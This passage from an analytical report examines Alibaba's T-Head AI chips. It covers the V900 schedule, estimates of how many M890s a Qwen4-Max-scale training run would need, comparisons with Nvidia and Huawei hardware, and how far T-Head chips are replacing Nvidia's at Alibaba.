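Alibaba has brought the V900 forward by about six months. In May, Caixin's *Alibaba Expands AI Push With Model Update, New Chip* (2026) gave the chip's date as the third quarter of 2027. That date appeared in a summary that Caixin labels as AI-generated, but TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance* and Digital Citizen confirmed it in their reports on T-Head's roadmap. In September, Alibaba announced mass production and sales for the first quarter of 2027 instead.

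JiWei confirmed that this was a change of plan and quoted a T-Head vice-president, Gao Hui, as saying that neither customers nor the company could wait. Lu attributed the hurry to the shortage of computing power in China. The US rule on remote access came eight weeks later, so it can't have prompted the new date, although Alibaba may have expected a similar rule.

V900 supernodes are due a little after the chips. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Plans Zhenwu V900 Chip Mass Production in First Quarter of 2027* (2026) puts their launch in the first quarter. According to both the CFi.CN transcript and Wang, Wu told analysts that clusters of them would be in commercial use at scale in the second quarter. The two dates are compatible if, for example, Alibaba launches the supernodes in March and delivers them in quantity by June.

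The schedule for the new chips is tight. M890 supernodes went on sale about three months after the chip's launch, and another three months passed before Wu described them as in commercial use at scale. Wu said the new chips could train ultra-large-scale models in the first quarter, but the chip may be capable of this before Alibaba has connected enough of them to do it. The company could shorten the wait by using the first supernodes for Qwen, in line with Wu's plan to give its own large models priority.

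Much less is known about the J900. In May T-Head planned it for the third quarter of 2028 and promised a "breakthrough" in architecture but gave no specifications. On the November call Wu gave only the year. Global Times reported that both the V900 and the J900 would enter mass production in 2027, but Yicai's fuller version of the same sentence gives 2028 for the J900, so Global Times probably dropped that date when shortening the sentence.

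T-Head originally planned the two chips exactly a year apart, matching the annual upgrades reported in CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases new AI chip, stepping up hardware race*. The gap has grown to about eighteen months because the V900 was moved earlier and no new quarter has been announced for the J900.

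## Can these chips train a model of Qwen's size?

These chips can probably train a model of Qwen's size if Alibaba has enough of them and can keep them working together for months. A few hundred M890s have enough memory to hold a model as large as Qwen4-Max during training. Training it in about three months might take 17,000 of them, or twice as many under a less favorable interpretation of the chip's reported speed. Huawei has described pre-training a 718-billion-parameter model, a little under a third the size of Qwen4-Max, on its own Ascend chips. Alibaba does not seem to have published a comparable report on training with Zhenwu chips.

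### Memory sets the minimum

Inference needs the parameters and some space for the conversations in progress. Training needs several more numbers for every parameter. The usual allowance is 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, as a 16-bit number
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the correction that the chips worked out from the latest batch
- 4 bytes for the precise copy of the parameter, as a 32-bit number
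- 8 bytes for two running averages, of recent gradients and of their squares, which the optimiser uses to decide how far to move the parameter

For Qwen4-Max's 2.4 trillion "backbone" parameters, the total is

2.4 trillion × 16 bytes = 38.4 terabytes.

Holding that much would take 267 M890s, at 144 gigabytes each. Two of Alibaba's 128-chip racks would fall slightly short, and a customer renting 64-chip supernodes would need at least five. 陈 (Chen, 2026) reported in *阿里云：真武芯片超节点已成功适配Qwen3.8* that one such supernode was enough to run Qwen3.8, a model of the same size. Inference takes fewer chips because it needs only an eighth as much memory for the parameters.

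The 16 bytes apply if Alibaba trains every parameter with AdamW, a common optimiser. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that China Telecom used a newer one, Muon, for its Xing 4 models. Muon keeps one running average instead of two for most parameters, which would reduce the minimum to about 200 M890s. With AdamW, storing the gradients as 32-bit numbers would raise the minimum to 300. The word "backbone" may also mean that Wu left some parts of the model out of his count.

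These totals exclude working data, the intermediate results that the chips save as a batch passes through the model and need again when they work backwards from its errors. Huawei's Pangu Team ran short of memory for these results while training its 718-billion-parameter model, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). It had the chips recalculate some results and temporarily moved others to the host computers' memory. By the 16-byte rule, that model needed at least 180 chips with 64 gigabytes each, and Huawei spread the model's experts over 512 chips.

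Future Qwen models will need more memory. In September, Alibaba (2026) said that Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 would have 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A model with 10 trillion parameters needs 160 terabytes, the combined memory of 1,112 M890s. It would fit in one V900 supernode of a thousand chips, leaving about a quarter of the memory for working data.

### How engineers divide the work

*Pangu Ultra* (Pangu Team, 2025) describes in detail how Huawei trained an earlier model on 8,192 Ascend chips, splitting the work across them in several ways at once. The model is dense, meaning that every token uses all 135 billion parameters.

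The eight chips in each server split every large multiplication, each handling a slice of the tables. They had to combine their results repeatedly within each layer, which is practical only over very fast links. The model's layers were spread across eight servers. Each server held about an eighth of them and passed its results to the next, which takes much less traffic. These 64 chips held one copy of the model, and the cluster held 128 copies, each working on its own share of the batch.

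The servers in a production line spend part of their time idle. When a batch starts, the last server has to wait for the first seven, and at the end the first server waits for the others. If there are *p* servers in the line and each copy's share of the batch is cut into *n* pieces, the idle fraction is

(*p* − 1) / (*p* − 1 + *n*).

Huawei's main batch of 2,048 text sequences gave each copy of the model 16 pieces, so the eight servers in its line would have been idle for 7/23 of the time, or about 30%. The engineers reduced this to 6.8% by giving each server six small groups of layers from different parts of the model, so that work reached the end of the line sooner. Adding chips increases the idle time because more copies share the same batch, so each has fewer pieces to keep its line busy.

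Mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen's flagships are harder to divide among chips because the choice of experts changes with every token. If too many tokens go to one expert, the other chips have to wait for the chip that holds it. Engineers can cap the number of tokens each expert processes and let the rest skip it. Huawei tried a cap of 1.5 times the average load, but 8% of tokens still skipped experts in the 718-billion-parameter model, compared with 6% in a 20-billion-parameter model. It decided instead to process every token and move experts between chips to balance the work.

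Traffic between servers was also a constraint. In the cluster for the dense model, Huawei's chips had fast links only to the seven others in the same server, and links to chips in other servers carried 25 gigabytes a second. For the mixture-of-experts model, the engineers reorganised the traffic so that most exchanges between experts stayed inside a server.

Alibaba has an easier starting point, since 64 M890s can exchange data at 800 gigabytes a second. China Telecom's experience suggests how much this could help. It trained on Huawei supernodes, kept the most frequent exchanges inside them, and was able to do without a production line.

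Hardware failures also slow training. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. After each interruption, engineers have to repeat the work done since the last saved copy of the model. For Qwen4-Max, each copy would be around 30 terabytes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Nvidia's recent B300 chips ran at 21% of peak speed when pre-training was steady, but averaged 18% once the slow periods after restarts were counted. Alibaba has not published a failure rate for the M890.

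### Speed decides how many thousands

The 267 chips that can hold Qwen4-Max would take many years to train it. The time depends on the amount of arithmetic, the peak speed of the chips and the share of that peak that goes into useful work. Engineers call this share model FLOPs utilisation, which *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines as the arithmetic a model theoretically needs for the tokens processed each second, divided by the chip's peak. Then

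time = 6 × parameters in use per token × tokens ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation).

Wu gave only the total number of parameters, so the other figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, about 4% of the total, and learns from 40 trillion tokens. Training it would take 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The only figure for the M890's speed comes from the trade press. Mujtaba's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA's Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* puts it at 0.6 petaflops, or 600 trillion operations a second, on 16-bit numbers. Peddie's *Alibaba's T-Head builds China's Nvidia alternative* gives the same number, perhaps from the same source.

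At 30% utilisation, which Huawei achieved with its mixture-of-experts model, one M890 would need more than 4,200 years. The 267 chips would need nearly 16 years, and 17,000 chips about three months. Doubling the number of tokens or parameters in use would double the number of chips needed.

The 0.6 petaflops (600 trillion operations a second) may overstate the M890's training speed. Chip companies often advertise a speed that assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that doubles the rate when half the values in a table are zero, but training seldom benefits from it. Mujtaba called the M890 comparable to Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip that reaches 312 trillion operations a second without the shortcut and 624 trillion with it. This suggests that the M890's figure also assumes sparsity. If so, its ordinary speed is about 300 trillion, and the example would take 34,000 chips.

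### Comparison with Nvidia's chips

The table repeats the example, at 30% utilisation, for chips whose 16-bit speed is known or reported. The Nvidia B200 and Huawei 910C figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links to other chips | Chips to hold 38.4 TB | Chips for a three-month run |
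|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head M890 | 600 (press reports) | 144 GB | Not published | 800 GB/s | 267 | 17,000 |
| T-Head V900 | Not published | 216 GB | Not published | 1,200 GB/s | 178 | – |
| Huawei 910C | 780 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 700 GB/s | 300 | 13,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 400 | 69,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 273 | 10,000 |
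| Nvidia B200 | 2,500 | 192 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 200 | 4,100 |

The link speeds for Nvidia and Huawei include traffic in both directions. Alibaba hasn't said whether its figures do too. If they cover only one direction, the M890's links are nearly as fast as the B200's.

The M890 is close to the H200 in memory and probably in chip-to-chip links, but it is much slower at arithmetic, with 60% of the H200's speed or perhaps only 30%. The B200 is at least four times as fast as the M890, and Nvidia has announced a faster generation, Rubin.

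The H20, which Chinese state television has used as a benchmark for T-Head's chips, is a poor standard for training. Nvidia slowed the chip's arithmetic but left its memory fast. *Pangu Ultra MoE* notes that arithmetic usually limits training while memory access usually limits inference. The H20 is therefore much better at serving models than at training them, and a chip can be several times as fast as an H20 and still be slower than an H200.

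For the same reason, the M890's unpublished memory bandwidth matters more for inference than for training. The chip's 800 gigabytes a second is the speed of the links between chips, as the engineer manishklach pointed out in *Zhenwu M890*, though some readers have taken it for the memory bandwidth. For training, the most important missing figure is an official 16-bit speed without sparsity. It would also help if Alibaba published the M890's 8-bit speed, since many developers now do much of their training in 8 bits.

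The V900's speed is harder to estimate. If Alibaba's claim of three times the M890's performance applies to 16-bit arithmetic, the V900 performs between 900 and 1,800 trillion operations a second, which ranges from slightly below an H200's speed to nearly twice it. At the top of that range, about 5,600 V900s could complete the example training run in three months.

Developers can train leading models on chips slower than Nvidia's best. Google trained Gemini models on its own TPU v5p. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists that chip at 459 trillion operations a second with 95 gigabytes of memory. The M890 has more memory and may be faster. But Google can connect 8,960 v5p chips in one pod, and it had been building the software for its TPUs for years.

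### SAIL and the cost of leaving CUDA

CUDA is the software platform that Nvidia has developed for its chips since 2007. It includes a programming language and large libraries of "kernels", short programs each tuned to do one operation as fast as a particular chip allows. Most AI researchers use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the kernels for them, so they never write CUDA themselves.

T-Head's equivalent is SAIL, which Alibaba announced with the M890 in May 2026. *Alibaba targets Nvidia's dominant software ecosystem with open-source AI stack* (Cao, 2026) reports that T-Head made SAIL open source in July so that customers could move to Zhenwu chips more easily. Huawei and the chip designer Moore Threads had done something similar. *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* (Sherri Wang, 2026) connects the release with T-Head's expansion from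 single chips to supernodes and rented computing. After the V900's launch in September, T-Head made another open-source release. *亮出"中国最强AI芯片"还不够，平头哥又甩出一手开源* (QbitAI, 2026) notes that customers thinking of switching have to consider more than the chip's speed.

Alibaba promises that moving code to its chips will be easy. 钟 (Zhong, 2026) reported in *阿里云灵骏真武 M890 超节点实例正式上线，64 卡可承载十万亿参数大模型* that PyTorch and Megatron-LM, a widely used program for dividing large models among chips, run on SAIL without changes to customers' code. This is plausible for ordinary models, but companies that train the largest ones usually write some of their own kernels in CUDA, for instance to send tokens to experts, and someone has to rewrite those for the new chip.

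Code that runs can still be slow or give slightly wrong results. Two chips may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, and a small error in a gradient can ruin a model after weeks of training. Engineers therefore compare a chip's results with those from hardware they trust.

Tuning can speed up training more than a new generation of chips can. *Pangu Ultra MoE* reports that Huawei's engineers raised utilisation from 18.9% to 30%, so each chip did nearly 60% more useful work. China Telecom tested three software changes separately on 1,024 chips and found that they shortened each training step by 9.1%, 6.9% and 15.2%.

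SAIL probably still had plenty of room for such gains in May. Alibaba says the kernel that a Qwen model wrote for the M890 in its 35-hour test ran ten times as fast as T-Head's official version. The company presented this as proof of the model's skill, but it is equally evidence that at least one of T-Head's own kernels was very slow. But if models can now write good kernels in a day or two, CUDA's long head start will matter less.

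Alibaba also has an advantage over T-Head's outside customers. It employs both the chips' designers and the people who train Qwen, and it needs the chips to run only a few model designs well, whereas Nvidia has to support almost everyone's.

### What engineers have trained on other Chinese chips

*JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training an image model on K100 chips from the Chinese designer Hygon, with about 80 petaflops of total computing power. Huawei's Ascend chips have the best-documented record of training large language models.

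| Model | Published | Parameters | Chips | Work done | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 135 billion, dense | 8,192 Ascend | Pre-training and post-training | 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascend | Pre-training and post-training | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion | About 1,000 Ascend 910C | Post-training only | 34.9% |
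| Xing4.1-Preview | November 2026 | 285 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Pre-training and post-training | – |

Pangu Ultra was trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a little less than half as many as the Qwen example. Its chips were probably Ascend 910Bs. Huawei has never published that chip's specifications, but *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) gives an outside estimate of 400 trillion operations a second. At that speed the pre-training would have taken about ten weeks. The team reported no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's errors that can spoil a run.

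Pangu Ultra MoE is closer to Qwen in design. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second, a rate at which 10 trillion would take about 80 days. Huawei judged the resulting model comparable to DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. In both papers Huawei is describing chips it sells, and *Pangu Ultra* ends its summary with an offer to commercial customers. But the numbers are detailed enough to check against one another, and the figures for idle time and utilisation are consistent.

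Others found Ascend chips much harder to use. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run for its next model on them, despite help from Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable hardware, slower links between chips and weaker software.

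Progress in the following year was mostly in post-training. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, June 2026) reported that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips, though more companies were trying. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) likewise found that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but struggling with training.

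Feng's subject was the DeepSeek-V4-Pro project in Shenzhen, which adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters of a finished model. It is the closest of these projects to Qwen4-Max in size. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, traced the claim to the Shenzhen government. *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026), by the technology site Kuai Keji, gives the fullest figures, reporting that the team got the model running within a month and completed more than 1,500 steps without skipping one.

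The project shows that about 1,000 Chinese chips can hold and update a model of this size, but it is a weak test of endurance. At the final rate of 27 seconds a step, 1,500 steps would take just over 11 hours, although the team spent several days on the training. A full pre-training run lasts months and needs many more chips.

China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, released in late November 2026, is better evidence of endurance. QbitAI (量子位) reports in *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) that the model was trained from start to finish on Huawei's chips and software. In that month's SuperCLUE, a Chinese ranking of models, it tied for third place for AI agents and came third for coding. But it has an eighth as many parameters as Qwen4-Max and uses only 17 billion of them for each token.

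### How strong is Alibaba's case?

QbitAI said that news of training on Chinese chips had usually consisted of a line saying it worked or a few scattered scores, whereas China Telecom published a 32-page report. Wu's announcement about Qwen was brief, and Alibaba has given no utilisation figures or record of failures for the run.

Outside analysts have mostly commented on the hardware. In *Alibaba Unveils AI Chip in Bid to Counter Nvidia*, Myron Xie of SemiAnalysis said that Zhenwu chips trailed leading Western chips in computing power, memory and bandwidth. Brady Wang of Counterpoint Research said the M890 might not match the H200 but called it a "believable replacement" within China. They can both be right, because Alibaba can make up for slower chips by using more of them, as long as they work well together, though training then costs more and uses more electricity.

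Software and systems are the bigger uncertainty. The DIGITIMES commentary *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) argued that competing with the H200 depends on these as well as on raw speed. It was responding to Iluvatar CoreX, another Chinese designer, whose chip had beaten the H200 on selected measures.

The case for post-training Qwen on M890s is fairly strong. The Shenzhen team did similar work with about 1,000 Huawei chips, and the M890 has slightly more memory than the 910C and is connected by fast links in larger groups than the chips in Huawei's 2025 servers were. The published specifications don't rule out pre-training either. But a model of Qwen4-Max's size would need at least twice as many chips as Huawei or China Telecom used, running newer software. It is also unclear from the disputed remark about "ultra-large-scale" models whether even Wu thinks the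 M890 is ready for that. If Alibaba's engineers start at the 19% utilisation Huawei had before its improvements, the example run would need about 27,000 M890s, even at the higher estimate of the chip's speed.

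## How far do T-Head chips replace Nvidia's at Alibaba?

Wu expects T-Head to supply most of the AI chips that Alibaba adds from about 2027, but Nvidia chips probably still provide most of the company's computing power. Alibaba bought and rented Nvidia chips for years before T-Head had many to offer, and it has little reason to switch them off during a shortage. It has already moved some inference to Chinese chips. It has also trained small models on its own chips since early 2025, but its largest models have probably depended on Nvidia.

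### Training

*Alibaba and Baidu Adopt Their Own AI Chips in Major Shift for Chinese Tech* (Qianer Liu, The Information, 2025) cites four people with direct knowledge who said that Alibaba and the search company Baidu had begun training AI models on chips they had designed themselves, "partly replacing" Nvidia's. Reuters relayed the report the same day, 11 September 2025, in *Alibaba, Baidu begin using their own chips for training AI models* (Sophia, 2025). Alibaba had been using its chips for smaller models since early that year, while Baidu was still experimenting with its Kunlun P800 chip on new versions of its Ernie model, according to The Standard's *Alibaba Baidu begin using own chips to train AI models*.

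Small models are easier to train because they fit on a few chips, where slow links and occasional failures do much less harm than in a run across thousands. Wu's November 2026 statement therefore goes well beyond the 2025 report if the next Qwen model is large. If it is small, he may have been describing work Alibaba had been doing for nearly two years, now on a newer chip.

Liu attributed the change to American export controls, which had steadily weakened the chips Nvidia could sell in China, and to the Chinese government's pressure on companies to use homegrown chips. Both reasons would apply even if T-Head's chips were worse than Nvidia's.

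Alibaba also kept working with Nvidia, and on 24 September 2025, less than two weeks after Liu's article, it announced a partnership on "physical AI", AI for robots, self-driving cars and other machines. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, a newsletter's account of that day's conference, lists the Nvidia software that Alibaba Cloud was to offer its customers, including the robot simulator Isaac Sim. Nvidia develops these tools for its own chips, so customers who adopt them have a reason to keep renting Nvidia hardware.

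Indirect evidence suggests that Qwen's recent flagships depended mainly on Nvidia chips. Tan and Epoch AI both reached that conclusion about Alibaba's best models, and the timing of T-Head's products fits it. Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, was already the flagship in August 2026, the month the first M890 supernodes went on sale. Its pre-training must have begun months earlier, when nearly all the chips T-Head had shipped were older ones such as the 810E.

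The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, rates T-Head's earlier chips at about 15% of an H100's speed, the same as Nvidia's H20. The example run for a model of Qwen4-Max's size would therefore take roughly 69,000 of them for three months. T-Head had shipped enough chips for that, but Alibaba would have had to gather them in one place and synchronize them. About 4,100 rented B200s could do the same work. Qwen4-Max came out in November, so M890s could have helped with its later stages, but they arrived too late to have done much of its pre-training unless Alibaba kept a large early batch for itself.

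Wu also made the much bolder prediction that most models will eventually rely entirely on domestic chips for both pre-training and post-training. He gave no date in the remarks that 21st Century Business Herald quotes, and the prediction covers any Chinese chip, so models that customers train on Huawei's Ascend would also count.

The forecast is also about the number of models, which is a poor guide to the amount of computing. By September 2025 Alibaba had released more than 300 open models of all sizes. If a company trained 99 small models and one flagship on the same number of tokens each, and the flagship used a hundred times as many parameters per token as each small model, the flagship would need about as much arithmetic as all the small models together. If only the flagship were trained on Nvidia chips, 99% of the company's models would be trained on domestic hardware, but Nvidia chips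 would still do about half the computing.

### Inference

T-Head and other Chinese designers are stronger in inference. Wu said Model Studio was already serving models on domestic chips, but he did not say what share of requests they handled. In prepared remarks reported by Yicai, he expected infrastructure built on Alibaba's own chips to "gradually" take on training, inference and agent work for both the company and its cloud customers.

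Alibaba can make this change piecemeal, for instance by putting a new Qwen model on M890s and leaving an older one on H20s.

Demand for the older T-Head chips seems healthy. TrendForce (2026) reported in March that Alibaba Cloud would raise the price of renting the 810E by 5% to 34% from 18 April. Alibaba would be unlikely to raise the price of a chip its customers avoided, but demand for AI computing was surging worldwide, and almost any usable chip could find a customer. TrendForce also cites a report in EE Times China that the 810E performs comparably to the H20 and better than the A800, a version of Nvidia's A100 made for the Chinese market with slower links.

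ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers also bought about 1.5 million H20s, which suit inference well, before the United States stopped sales in April 2025. The November rule doesn't take away any H20s that Alibaba owns, and they will stay useful for years. For now, T-Head's chips are probably adding to Alibaba's inference capacity more than they are replacing Nvidia's chips.

Wu's plan to prioritize training when allocating T-Head's flagship chips could even limit their use in inference. Wu said Alibaba will meet some of its own inference needs with chips from other Chinese companies (quoted in Chen Ting, 2026, *阿里巴巴CEO吴泳铭：公司绝大部分新增AI芯片供给将以自研平头哥国产芯片为主*, National Business Daily).

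Alibaba now intends to save its best domestic chips for training because it can no longer count on getting enough foreign ones, which is nearly the reverse of "train outside, infer inside".

### New chips

Wu's forecast that T-Head would account for the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips drew the most attention of any forecast after the Qwen announcement, but reports differ on when this would begin. Chen Ting has him saying "2027 and after". *吴泳铭：2027年后阿里绝大部分新增AI芯片将由平头哥和国产芯片供应* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet 时代财经, and Yicai Global both have "after 2027", which strictly means from 2028.

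Chen's wording is probably more reliable, because people often say "after 2027" when they mean from 2027 on, and a reporter is unlikely to add "and" by accident. But 2028 would be much easier to achieve, since V900 supernodes will not be in use at scale until the second quarter of 2027.

The share is also vague. According to both Chinese reports, "the vast majority" of new supply will be "mainly" (为主) T-Head's. Such redundancy is normal in speech, but the wording is too imprecise to attribute a figure such as 90% to Wu.

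T-Head could supply a high share of Alibaba's new chips without making an enormous number of them. If Alibaba can buy very few Nvidia chips, most of the chips it buys will be Chinese. A rising T-Head share would then partly reflect the loss of Nvidia supply, and Alibaba could end up with fewer new chips than it had planned.

Wu's forecast probably doesn't cover rented computing either, since a company that rents B200s in Japan gains computing power without acquiring any chips. Alibaba could therefore meet the forecast and still train a flagship model on rented Nvidia chips.

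### The chips already in use

Even an accurate forecast about new chips would reveal little about Alibaba's total computing power, because the total includes everything added in earlier years. In a made-up example, a company starts 2027 with 100 units of computing power, 80 from Nvidia chips and 20 from T-Head's. It adds 40 units in 2027 and 60 in 2028, with 90% of each year's addition coming from T-Head and the rest from other Chinese designers. It retires no chips.

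| Hypothetical company | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| T-Head | 20 | 56 | 110 |
| Other Chinese chips | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 140 | 200 |
| T-Head's share of that year's additions | – | 90% | 90% |
| T-Head's share of the total | 20% | 40% | 55% |

After a year of buying nine-tenths of its new computing power from T-Head, the company still gets most of its total computing power from Nvidia. T-Head's share passes half only in the second year. If the company added 100 units in 2027 instead of 40, T-Head would have 55% by the end of that year. The speed of the change depends on how much computing power the company adds relative to what it already has, and Wu gave neither number.

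A slowdown in investment would therefore keep the old chips important for longer. Yicai Global reported that Alibaba was moving past its peak spending on AI infrastructure, and Wu had warned that the data-centre target might be lowered.

Losing rented Nvidia chips would instead raise T-Head's share. Suppose that 40 of the company's 80 Nvidia units are in rented data centres abroad, and that it has to give them up during 2027. T-Head would finish the year with 56 units out of 100, but the company would have no more computing power than it started with. Alibaba could therefore run mostly on its own chips because of a change that was bad for Qwen.

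According to Yicai Global, Wu expected margins in cloud and AI to improve significantly by 2028, compared with Alibaba's "previous reliance mainly on externally bought chips". That phrase is the newspaper's paraphrase and would include chips from Huawei as well as Nvidia, but it implies that T-Head had supplied less than half of Alibaba's chips in the past. 21st Century Business Herald reported that Wu also said domestic computing would keep rising as a proportion of the total, but he did not give the current proportion.

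The best-known independent estimates of AI chip stocks give a total for China but no separate figure for Alibaba. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how much computing power large companies have, but groups all Chinese owners together. It also leaves out smuggled chips and counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, so even a separate figure for Alibaba calculated the same way would omit the Nvidia chips it rents from others in Southeast Asia.

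ChinaTalk counted each supplier's chips and converted them to H100 equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. The estimate seems to date from the spring of 2026, before T-Head launched the M890.

| Computing power available to China | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| of which T-Head | 70,500 |
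| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million |

The T-Head figure represents about 470,000 chips, more than any Chinese designer except Huawei had sold. They make up only 2.5% of the total computing power because each one is slow by current standards.

Many of those chips aren't available for Qwen. EE Times suggested that more than 60% were deployed for commercial customers, according to TrendForce. Some have gone to other companies' data centres. For example, Geopolitechs reports that T-Head supplied about 72% of the AI chips for a data centre that the telecoms operator China Unicom was building in Qinghai, in western China. Others may be in Alibaba's own data centres but rented out, in which case its researchers can't use them.

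On these figures, if Alibaba kept 40% of T-Head's chips for itself, it had about 28,000 H100 equivalents of them. It could have gotten the same computing power by buying about 6% of the foreign chips that China imported legally, or about 15% if it kept every T-Head chip. Alibaba probably bought well over 6% and may well have bought more than 15%, since it was among the major Chinese companies placing large orders for Nvidia chips, as Blablová and Rahman noted.

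That calculation leaves out rented chips. ChinaTalk estimates China's use of those at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100 equivalents, including Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, but doesn't give Alibaba's share. It doubts that Chinese developers can use this capacity for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. Latency would seriously hinder a training run spread across several distant sites. It matters much less when all the chips are in one data centre in Malaysia and only the engineers are in Hangzhou, which is how Tan thinks Alibaba trained its best models.

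Alibaba's mix of chips has been shifting towards T-Head since ChinaTalk made its estimate. If an M890 is three times as fast as an 810E, every 100,000 M890s add about 45,000 H100 equivalents, nearly two-thirds as much as all the T-Head chips in the table. T-Head could overtake Nvidia in the data centres Alibaba owns within a year or two, especially as the oldest Nvidia chips wear out, but the published numbers are too uncertain to show how close it is.

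### Alibaba's Nvidia budget for 2027

Two weeks after Wu's forecast, Reuters reported that Alibaba still had a large budget for Nvidia. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that Alibaba, Tencent, and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives (published by AsiaOne as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). Two of them said that Alibaba planned to spend more on T-Head.

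Alibaba has not decided how much to move. The companies were waiting to see how aggressively Washington would enforce the November rule, and none of the three answered Reuters' questions. Reuters gave no figure for Alibaba's original budget but reported that its planned overseas spending on Nvidia chips and related hardware exceeded Tencent's. One source said Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027.

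Alibaba probably planned to spend more than 30 billion yuan. However, Reuters described the Tencent figure as spending on Nvidia chips and the comparison as overseas spending on chips and related hardware, which may not be the same thing. The number also comes from one person.

Still, the figure gives a rough idea of how many chips T-Head would have to supply. Tencent's deal in Japan worked out at $80,000 per B200. At that price, 30 billion yuan would pay for about 56,000 B200s, with the computing power of some 140,000 H100s. That is twice ChinaTalk's estimate of the combined computing power of all T-Head chips sold by the spring. Matching those B200s would take about 230,000 M890s at their reported speed, or between 78,000 and 156,000 V900s if Alibaba's claim for that chip holds for 16-bit arithmetic. The price is only a rough guide, since a rental contract may last for years and also cover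 electricity and buildings.

The Reuters report is consistent with Wu's forecast, which was about where new chips would come from. Alibaba could buy nearly all its chips from T-Head while spending heavily on renting Nvidia's. But on the call, Wu presented domestic chips as the foundation of Alibaba's plans to 2030. In private, the company seems to want as much access to Nvidia as Washington allows, and seems to be putting off a decision about how much to give up.

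That would be sensible, because the executives and analysts Reuters consulted thought that domestic chips could slow model development, and they saw no guarantee that the gap with Nvidia would narrow. Moving spending to domestic chips also may not increase their supply, because Chinese factories can't keep up with demand.

### Tencent and ByteDance

Alibaba's two closest competitors are making the same shift with different suppliers.

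| | Tencent | Alibaba | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Nvidia plans for 2027 | At least 30 billion yuan (one source) | Overseas spending larger than Tencent's | Not reported |
| Amount moving to Chinese chips | As much as half under consideration | Part, amount undecided | Part, amount undecided |
| Main beneficiaries | Huawei and possibly Enflame | T-Head | Its own chips, Huawei and Cambricon |

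Tencent's plans are the most specific. AsiaOne reports that Tencent will move most of the budget to Chinese suppliers if it loses all access to Nvidia. Huawei was its largest domestic supplier in 2026 and one source expects it to remain so in 2027, although Tencent may also spend more on Enflame, a chipmaker it has invested in. Alibaba and ByteDance have more control because they design their own chips. They can fit the hardware to their models and avoid paying another designer's profit margin, but they still depend on outside factories.

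Tencent has also been more open about the drawback, admitting that its next Hunyuan model will take longer to train. But Martin Lau expected domestic chips to cover inference, particularly for Tencent's smaller and more efficient models. He thought American controls would "speed up" the Chinese chip industry in the long run, and said every Chinese company would have to rely on it, according to Ganglani.

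The loss is already affecting smaller developers. Reuters reported in late November that Z.AI, a Chinese start-up, was behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI warned that without overseas computing, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. The rule would cause these companies little delay if Chinese chips could fully replace Nvidia's for training and the companies could get enough of them.

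Alibaba may suffer less, since it has its own chips and gives its own models first call on them.

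## Can T-Head get enough chips made?

T-Head can probably get enough chips made to train a large Qwen model, but probably not enough in 2027 to replace all the Nvidia hardware Alibaba could lose. T-Head has no factory and relies on a foundry, a company that makes chips that other companies design. Alibaba has not said which foundry makes the M890 or will make the V900. The most likely candidate is SMIC, China's largest foundry, which already has more orders than it can fill. High-bandwidth memory may be even scarcer than foundry capacity.

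### Who makes them

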